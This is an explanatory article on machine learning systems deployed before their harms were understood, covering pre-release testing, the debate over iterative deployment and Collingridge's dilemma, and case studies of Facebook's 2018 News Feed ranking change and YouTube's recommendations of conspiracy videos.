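# Machine learning systems released before their harms were understood: the record of testing, failure and correction

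## How machine learning products are tested, released and corrected

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. The term covers the model that orders a social media feed, the classifier that sorts posts into hateful and not hateful, and the chatbot. It also covers much simpler systems, such as a statistical score that adds up a few weighted facts about a defendant or a patient. Companies and governments have often put such systems into use and found out afterwards what harm they did. Some developers defend this as the only practical way to learn. Their critics answer that the public is harmed while developers learn. Much of the disagreement is about how much a developer can find out before anyone uses the product.

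### The usual path to release

Development starts with training. Engineers use records such as clicks, arrests, hospital admissions or text to adjust the model until it does well on a chosen target. The target is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. For example, a video site wants satisfied viewers but trains its model on viewing time. If the proxy diverges from the real aim, later tests that rely on the same proxy will not detect the difference.

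The next step is offline evaluation, in which the developer tests the model on stored data or fixed prompts before any user meets it. For a risk score, the developer holds back some of the old records and checks the predictions against them. For a chatbot, the developer runs large sets of prompts and grades the replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest public account of how the company reviews a ChatGPT update, lists test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. Good results on one hospital's records may not carry over to another hospital, so researchers value external validation, in which people other than the developer test the model on data from somewhere it was not trained. Tests on stored data also miss how people respond to a system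 once it is in use. For example, a new ranking may change what people post, and posts from the year before won't reflect that change.

In red teaming, people attack a system to find how it fails. This works well for misuse that a tester can imagine and provoke in a short session, but less well for harm to an ordinary, contented user over several months. According to OpenAI, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user. Experienced staff at the company also talk with each new model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks".

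The company then runs a small A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Random assignment makes the results good evidence of cause and effect, at least for whatever the company records. OpenAI lists its measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. A user who likes a product that is bad for them counts as a success on all of these. A test of a few weeks will not detect an effect that takes a year to appear, and comparing users with other users leaves out third parties, such as a person defamed in a recommended video.

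After full release, the developer monitors usage data and complaints, while journalists and outside researchers run their own checks. Wide use helps reveal rare failures. If a failure affects one user in a million, a test on 10,000 people will almost certainly miss it, but a product with 100 million users will produce about a hundred cases. The developer can issue a patch, such as a new filter, a changed weight or an edit to a chatbot's standing instructions. It can also roll back to the previous version or withdraw the product. Incremental correction means making a series of small changes while the system stays in use.

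Few systems pass through all of these stages. An A/B test works much better for a website with millions of visitors than for a court that buys a score for its judges to use.

### Measuring a score

Most disputes about risk scores and classifiers involve four numbers. Suppose a bank's model predicts which of 1,000 borrowers will miss a payment, and 100 of the borrowers do. The base rate, the share of the group that actually had the outcome, is 10%.

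| | Missed a payment | Paid on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 80 of 260, or about 31%. The model flags four in five of those who miss a payment, but more than two thirds of the people it flags would have paid.

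Much of this depends on the base rate. If 400 of another 1,000 borrowers miss a payment and the model makes errors at the same rates, it flags 320 people correctly and 120 wrongly, and the positive predictive value rises to 73%. The model therefore treats the two groups equally when they are compared by false positive rate, but not when they are compared by positive predictive value.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first group contains 90,000 possible pairs of one borrower who missed a payment and one who paid. An AUC of 0.88 means that the model ranks the borrower who missed the payment as riskier in 79,200 of those pairs. Developers like to quote the AUC because it does not depend on the cut-off for raising a flag, but this also means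 it does not measure how many false alarms staff will have to deal with. None of the four numbers measures whether flagging people helped them or anyone else.

### The argument for learning through release

OpenAI has defended early release at the greatest length, calling it "iterative deployment". Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company said it could not predict all the good uses or abuses of its systems, so it would release them gradually, with safeguards, to a widening group and improve them based on what it saw. OpenAI had begun giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

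A broader version appears in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at most mental work, to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view it makes sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, and in 2019 OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with each one providing lessons for making the next one safe and society having time to adapt. OpenAI therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", though it may limit a future model to trusted users or closed settings if the risks outweigh the benefits.

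The argument also assumes that mistakes are easy to correct if they are caught early. Unlike a carmaker, which has to recall its cars one by one, a web company can change a model for everyone at once. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A mistake found while a product has few users has also hurt few people. Microsoft made much the same argument in 2016, when it defended working in public after its chatbot Tay failed.

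Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's statement set the burden of proof in a way he thought favoured release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A harm that builds up slowly could rarely produce such evidence before launch.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should pair testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. The use it described took place inside the company, which is good evidence for small, closely watched releases but gives much less support to releasing a new version to hundreds of millions of people in a day or two. The term "iterative deployment" has covered both kinds of release.

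### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic opposing argument is the "dilemma of control", which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can change a technology easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time it knows enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol, and by the time everyone could see them, whole cities depended on driving. Other things adapt to a technology until changing it means changing them too, which he called entrenchment. For a social media feed, these would include publishers who write for the ranking and advertisers who pay for the attention it brings.

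Collingridge thought society would never get certainty, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct rather than waiting for it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the definition of such a decision: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does only small damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and at little expense. A defender of iterative deployment could accept this definition, so the two sides disagree less about step-by-step release itself than about whether a given product meets these conditions. Replacing the software quickly is not enough to meet them. If a family loses its home because a score wrongly marked it as fraudulent, rolling back the software does not return the home. The mistake may also be slow to discover, since an applicant turned down by a hidden score may never learn that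 the score existed.

Croy also pointed out that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, chiefly for monitoring, and that a developer who cannot predict any harms cannot tell what to monitor or how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for measuring exhaust fumes in city air. Even a policy of learning from mistakes therefore requires some foresight, and monitoring after release does not fully make up for failing to imagine harms beforehand.

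The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lagged and then largely caught up, as it did with car pollution. It counts this as success only where the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime. It also finds that regulators did best where the mechanism of harm was already familiar, as with known pollutants, and had more trouble where the risk depended heavily on how people responded to the technology. Recommender systems and chatbots look much more like the second kind of problem, although the article's evidence comes mainly from pollution, nuclear power and aviation.

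### Four questions, and two kinds of fix

Whether a release was a reasonable experiment depends on its details, most of which can be found by asking four questions: what testing the developer did before release, why that testing didn't prevent the harm, how long correction took, and whether small successive fixes worked or the developer eventually had to redesign or withdraw the system. The second question needs particular care because better tests would have helped if the developer ran no relevant test or measured the wrong thing, but not if it saw the warning and released the system anyway.

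Time to correction can run from a system's release to either the announcement of a fix or, more strictly, a change that measurably reduced the harm. A company can announce a change within days, but the stricter definition requires someone to measure the same thing before and after the change. Sometimes the announcement and the measured reduction are years apart, and sometimes nobody ever takes the second measurement.

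*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often people in the United States turned to chatbots for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. It puts such conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in about 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The safeguards seem to have improved, since the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number of bad responses rose by two thirds. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures about its own models to every other chatbot. The paper's simulation also gave only 59% weight to the reading that the rate fell while use grew.

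### What a collection of failures leaves out

Public knowledge of such cases comes largely from incident collections. The best known, the AI Incident Database, gathers reports, mostly news articles, of alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

These counts cannot give a failure rate, because the database has no entries for systems that companies released without incident. They are also a poor guide to how many failures occurred. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise an AI system's part in it, a record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the database's editors have to pick up the report and judge it in scope. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user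 passes through these filters easily. A credit score that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably go unrecorded, and its owner may replace it before anyone has identified the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a single event that a newspaper could report.

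The totals also depend on where the editors look for incidents. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, many of them about Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos there had prompted the editors to search older local coverage, and warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

Well-documented cases can show that a certain kind of test missed a certain kind of harm, and how that happened, but not how often it happens or whether releasing first goes wrong more often than it goes right. Time to correction is also biased, because it can be measured only for harms that people found and fixed. Harms that continue unnoticed have no end date, so an average over the known cases will tend to be too short.

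## Facebook's 2018 change to News Feed ranking

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered posts in News Feed, the personalised stream that users see when they open the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over passively consumed videos and articles, because research suggested that passive use was worse for users' well-being. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. By the end of the year, some of its staff were warning that the feed rewarded angry and divisive posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, described those warnings in September 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents on the subject to Congress and the US financial regulator.

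### How the feed scored a post

Before showing a post to a user, a ranking model estimates how likely that user is to like it, comment on it or respond in some other way. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The weights are a business decision about how much each kind of response is worth. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, took these values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note:

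| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook classed a comment as significant if it had about five or more different words. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

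Two invented posts show the effect. In one, a friend shares a photo of a new puppy. In the other, a friend accuses the local school board of lying to parents. Suppose the model predicts these responses from every 1,000 people who see each post:

| | Puppy | School board |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 50 |
| Emoji reactions | 30 | 80 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 20 |
| Long comments | 10 | 40 |
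| All responses | 245 | 190 |
| Points | 675 | 1,750 |

The puppy post gets more responses, but the accusation post scores more than two and a half times as many points, over two thirds of them from long comments. A comment calling the author a disgrace earns the same 30 points as one offering congratulations. The multiplier for closeness partly offsets this. If all the responses to the accusation came from strangers, it would score 525, less than the puppy post, but if they came from members of the same group, it would score 875 and still rank higher.

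The real ranking had more terms than this, including "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in one user's feed because it was likely to start arguments among other people.

### What Facebook tested before launch

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. The company also had an internal motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, staff never established why and feared that users might eventually leave.

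The News Feed team settled on the new target in November 2017 and had little more than a month to choose the weights. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used earlier experiments, in which some posts were given a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook then ran three tests of the formula, at various strengths, on a subset of users.

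Facebook did a fair amount of work for a month, but it mostly studied whether people valued interaction and did not examine which posts provoked it. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the internal account did not mention surveying users about the content of posts or comments. The final weights also fit some of the survey results poorly. Many users cared little whether anyone reshared their posts, yet a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like.

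Before launch, one employee asked colleagues whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to a Washington Post investigation recounted by Nieman Lab (2021). Colleagues answered that it was possible, and that the company was already working against posts that solicit responses. At least a few people therefore knew of the risk, and the company launched without settling the question.

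Better A/B tests might not have shown how publishers would respond to the new ranking. When only a small share of users has it, a publisher's traffic hardly changes, so the publisher has no reason to write differently until the full launch.

The launch went well by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. An internal note from November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018. Time spent fell in the August tests but appears among the gains in the later note.

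### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was now doing best. He cited a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but a Facebook researcher's analysis that November supported part of his complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the researcher found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and websites. This was only a correlation, but any publisher that could see its own figures could act on it.

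Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from posting half positive and half negative content to 80% negative, and had given the ranking change as the reason. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and there were similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame a platform for their own conduct, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the tone of politics changed, though better evidence of what campaign staff believed the feed rewarded. Constella Intelligence, an outside risk consultancy, counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. But its count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking,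 so it doesn't show how much the ranking change contributed.

### The corrections, 2018 to 2021

Facebook's first correction came quickly and addressed falling use rather than anger. In April 2018, Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used it on Android phones each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it put more recommended video back into the feed.

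In repeated surveys during summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The same month, another employee reported collecting evidence that politicians were exploiting the angry reaction. A study that November found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on low-quality political news and health misinformation than on other political and health posts.

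Facebook then lowered the weight of the angry reaction in steps. By December 2019 it was worth four likes instead of five. In early 2020 the company cut every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, keeping the weights equal because some staff were reluctant to rank one emotion above another. In September 2020 it approved a new scale, planned for around October 1, on which "angry" counted for nothing and "love" for two likes. The proposal records a discussion with the communications department about whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for "angry" would be easier to defend in public.

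According to Nieman Lab, Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the ranking weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent material, and were just as active as before. This is the clearest measured improvement in the episode, although the report does not give the size of the effects. The cut came almost two years and nine months after the new ranking launched.

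The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the original weights. It argued that an emoji is a stronger sign of interest than the default like because people choose one less often, and that the formula promoted far more affection than rage because users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The argument holds for the feed on average, but Facebook's researchers were worried about harm in the smaller set of political and health posts where angry reactions were common. The fix also had limits. If all 80 reactions to the invented school board post were angry, setting their weight to zero would cut its score from 1,750 to 1,350, still twice the puppy post's score.

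The other main correction concerned reshares. In early tests, reducing the downstream term for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists the launch announcement among the documents they published. In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change beyond those topics and beyond a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to her notes, he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, more than three and a half years after the 2018 launch, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

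One fix let Facebook's systems halve the score of any post they flagged as harmful. This was enough to push most of these posts far down the feed, but it failed for a few with scores as high as a billion, which stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He cited research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a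 team to track down such exploits.

Stone is surely right about the long trend, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking gave publishers and political parties a reason to post hostile material. That could be true even if the ranking had little effect on how divided society is.

Studies of public data cannot easily separate the effects of the ranking change from other causes. In 2022 researchers compared the Facebook and Twitter pages of local US party organisations, as Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. In the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts on Facebook doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more. Nothing similar happened on Twitter, which makes a general shift in political mood a less likely explanation. But the rise began months after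 the change, and Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was "implausible" that the change had caused the rise, because it had reduced the amount of public content, including posts from parties.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let seventeen outside academics work with its researchers to run randomised experiments on its platforms. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor the results.

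In the best-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months, while everyone else kept the normal ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The chronological group used both services much less. A Facebook employee had described a similar effect in May 2018, writing that use drops at once wherever the company turns ranking off.

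Switching to a chronological feed had mixed effects on what Facebook users saw. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that uncivil posts fell by 43%, which fits the complaint that ranking made the site angrier. But political content rose by 15.2%, and content from untrustworthy sources, normally about 2.6% of the feed, rose by 68.8%. Political attitudes did not measurably change, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one.

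*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a second experiment led by Guess, which removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. The 2018 formula had rewarded reshares heavily. Without them, users saw less than half as much political news and 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources. Polarisation again stayed the same, but users knew less about the news, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A later paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

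Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first results added to evidence that social media has little meaningful effect on political attitudes (quoted in AFP's *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*). The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more careful, saying they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same and that three months might be too short on platforms people had used for years.

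A dispute followed over whether the study had tested Facebook's normal feed. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the original paper had not reported these measures. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The study may therefore have made the everyday algorithm look better than it was. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the study's researchers had not discussed them much (Courthouse News).

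The emergency measures probably do not explain the whole difference. The ranked feed showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures lowered that content by 24% throughout the study and affected only the ranked feed, the normal ranked feed would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The finding on attitudes is harder to reassess, because nobody ran the experiment against the normal ranked feed.

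The more basic reason these results cannot show that the 2018 formula was harmless is that Facebook had already changed it by then. The company had removed the downstream term for political posts that spring, and it planned to set the weight of the angry reaction to zero about a week after the experiment began on September 24. Changing one person's feed also did not change what parties and publishers wrote. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. The experiments show that a few months of a different feed had little effect on the opinions of long-standing users, but they did not compare a country where everyone had the old ranking with one where nobody did.

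### Experiments on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so outsiders can run experiments on ranking without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Because some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

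Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's political opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

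The likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appear in a chronological feed too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If this explanation is right, we would expect the null results from Facebook in 2020 even if ranking had influenced people earlier, and a rollback would leave part of the effect in place.

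The study doesn't prove that last step, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two groups also differed from the start. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which requires a deliberate choice, and people who make that choice may react differently. The results come from one platform under one owner. They also concern a shift towards one party's positions, whereas the complaint about Facebook was that it made everyone angrier.

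Surveys of individuals may also miss changes in the pattern of debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated. This result concerns who interacts with whom in the model, which could change without any change in how people feel about their opponents.

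Two other experiments left the ranked feed on and changed what it promoted. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down on X. After ten days with fewer such posts, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties had changed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, though this did not last beyond the experiment. Rates of liking and resharing did not change significantly.

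Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tried five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, such as promoting posts that a classifier judged curious or compassionate, or adding news from credible outlets. Together these narrowed the gap in feelings by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the average gap among Americans has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and the changes had no effect on well-being or support for political violence.

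The platforms also lost little of people's time, about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 19 on X. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because the people who write posts would adapt to it, as publishers did in 2018. The experiment could not test this because it used a browser extension on only a few thousand computers.

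## YouTube's recommendations and conspiracy videos

YouTube adopted an engagement target almost six years before Facebook did. In March 2012 it began choosing suggested videos by how long they would keep people watching, rather than by how many views they would attract. By 2018 critics were saying that its recommendations led people from ordinary videos to conspiracy theories and political extremism. YouTube responded in January 2019, and both its own figures and an outside audit show that conspiracy videos then became less common among its recommendations. It is much less clear whether the earlier recommendations had radicalised many people.

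### Watch time and the neural recommender

Under the old target, a video could do well because people clicked on a misleading title or picture, even if they stopped watching after a few seconds. In August 2012 YouTube said it now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on later videos. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said it also gave video makers more chances to earn money. Viewing time rose immediately. When YouTube extended the target to its search results that October, it summarised the experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

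*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described the neural networks that later did this work. The system has two stages. The first, candidate selection, uses a person's viewing and search history to pick a few hundred videos out of millions. The second scores each of these videos by how long the person is likely to watch it, and the system recommends those with the highest scores. According to The Morning Paper's blog post on the research, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the system has about a billion adjustable numbers, which Google fitted to hundreds of billions of examples.

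The ranking model learns from past showings of videos to YouTube users. A showing without a click counts once, and a showing with a click counts in proportion to the time the person spent watching. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A clip with a misleading picture gets 100 clicks, but people watch for only one minute on average. A video claiming that NASA faked the moon landing gets 40 clicks, and people watch for ten minutes on average. The model learns a score equal to the minutes watched divided by the number of showings without a click, which is 100/900, or 0.11, for the clip and 400/960, or 0.42, for the moon video. These scores are close to the average viewing time per showing, 0.1 and 0.4 minutes. The old target would have favoured the clip, but the new one favours the moon video by almost four to one. An accurate documentary with the same clicks and viewing times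 would score the same as the moon video, because the target does not measure whether a video is true.

YouTube's engineers tested new versions of the recommendation system offline by checking how much viewing time the model mispredicted on data it had not seen. According to *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, they also kept adjusting the ranking formula in live A/B tests, because offline results did not reliably predict live results. Such tests can show that people watched for longer with the new version, but they show what people were watching after fifty recommendations only if somebody also sorts the videos by content. An average would also hide a small group of viewers whose viewing changed a lot.

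YouTube later began using likes, dislikes and survey answers to measure viewers' satisfaction as well as their watch time. This probably helped against clickbait, which annoys the people who fall for it. It would have done much less against videos promoting a false cure for cancer, since a viewer who believes in the cure may be very satisfied with the video.

### The borderline-content change

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. Kelleher noted in *Up Next* (2019) that the announcement came a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of the recommendations. It also came almost seven years after the move to watch time.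 YouTube did not remove the videos. People could still find them through search, and subscribers to a channel could still get them as recommendations.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, explains how the change worked. Outside evaluators rated videos according to public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and doctors advised on medical claims. A machine learning system learned from the evaluators' consensus and screened hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day for similar material, which YouTube recommended less. The change gave the recommendation system a new kind of information, because the ratings came from people judging a video's quality rather than from viewers' behaviour.

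The change began in the United States and reached the United Kingdom in August 2019, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New "Borderline Content"-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). By December, YouTube had only begun to extend it to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain, so viewers there waited most of a year longer than those in the United States.

YouTube reported its first result in June 2019. In *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, it wrote that the watch time such videos got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. A version of the same post on Google's Indian blog gave the figure as a fall in views instead of watch time.

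By December the company had made more than 30 changes and reported an average fall of 70% in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that they reached through "non-subscribed recommendations". According to a footnote, YouTube compared the 28 days from September 17 to October 14, 2019 with the time when it first acted in January. The figure leaves out viewing that began with a search, a link from another site or a recommendation to a subscriber, so it does not measure the change in total time spent on these videos, which YouTube put at a fraction of 1% of American viewing. Since YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline, outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

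### An independent count

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested YouTube's claim from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended watching next. They used American internet addresses and did not log in, so the recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history. They then analysed each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which came to more than 8 million recommendations in total.

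The researchers trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos from the title, description, transcript and comments. On 340 videos they had labelled by hand, it caught 86% of the conspiracy videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiracy videos. The researchers adjusted their totals for false alarms but not for conspiracy videos the classifier missed, so their estimates are probably somewhat low.

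At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations led to conspiracy videos. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. Faddoul and colleagues judged this mostly consistent with YouTube's figures, although they counted recommendations and YouTube counted watch time. But both comparisons start near a peak, and some of the fall might have happened without YouTube's changes, as interest in the conspiracy theories of late 2018 faded.

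The fall looks smaller when Faddoul and colleagues weight each recommendation by the views of the video it appears beside, since recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. By this measure, the share of conspiracy videos rose again after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than at the January announcement.

A change in which channels YouTube recommended helps explain the rebound. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell to under 0.5%, while five others rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five, which included Fox News and the Science Channel, mixed conspiracy material with legitimate videos. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube was judging whole channels and trusting the large ones too much. They also suggested that video makers had learned to avoid the classifier, or that YouTube had relaxed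 its criteria because people were watching less. They could not tell which of these had happened.

The fix worked best on the subjects that YouTube monitored most closely. The audit found few recommendations of videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, the three examples in the announcement, and none of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus. YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, the theory that a secret cabal controlled the American government. The audit used no accounts, so it could not show whether recommendations improved for people who already watched a lot of conspiracy videos, who were likely to see the most of them.

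### Whether recommendations radicalised viewers

YouTube could have recommended many conspiracy videos without changing what many people believed. The company said recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing time, which made the fear of mass radicalisation plausible. But most of the early evidence was individual stories, and researchers have since mainly studied political extremism rather than flat-earth videos or false cures.

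The best evidence from before the change is *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly and were slightly more common near the start. If recommendations pulled people towards the far right, such videos should have become more common towards the end. Regular viewers of far-right channels were also three times as likely as the average user to read far-right websites, which suggests that many of them already had those tastes before they came to YouTube. The far-right share of viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but the number of regular viewers did not rise.

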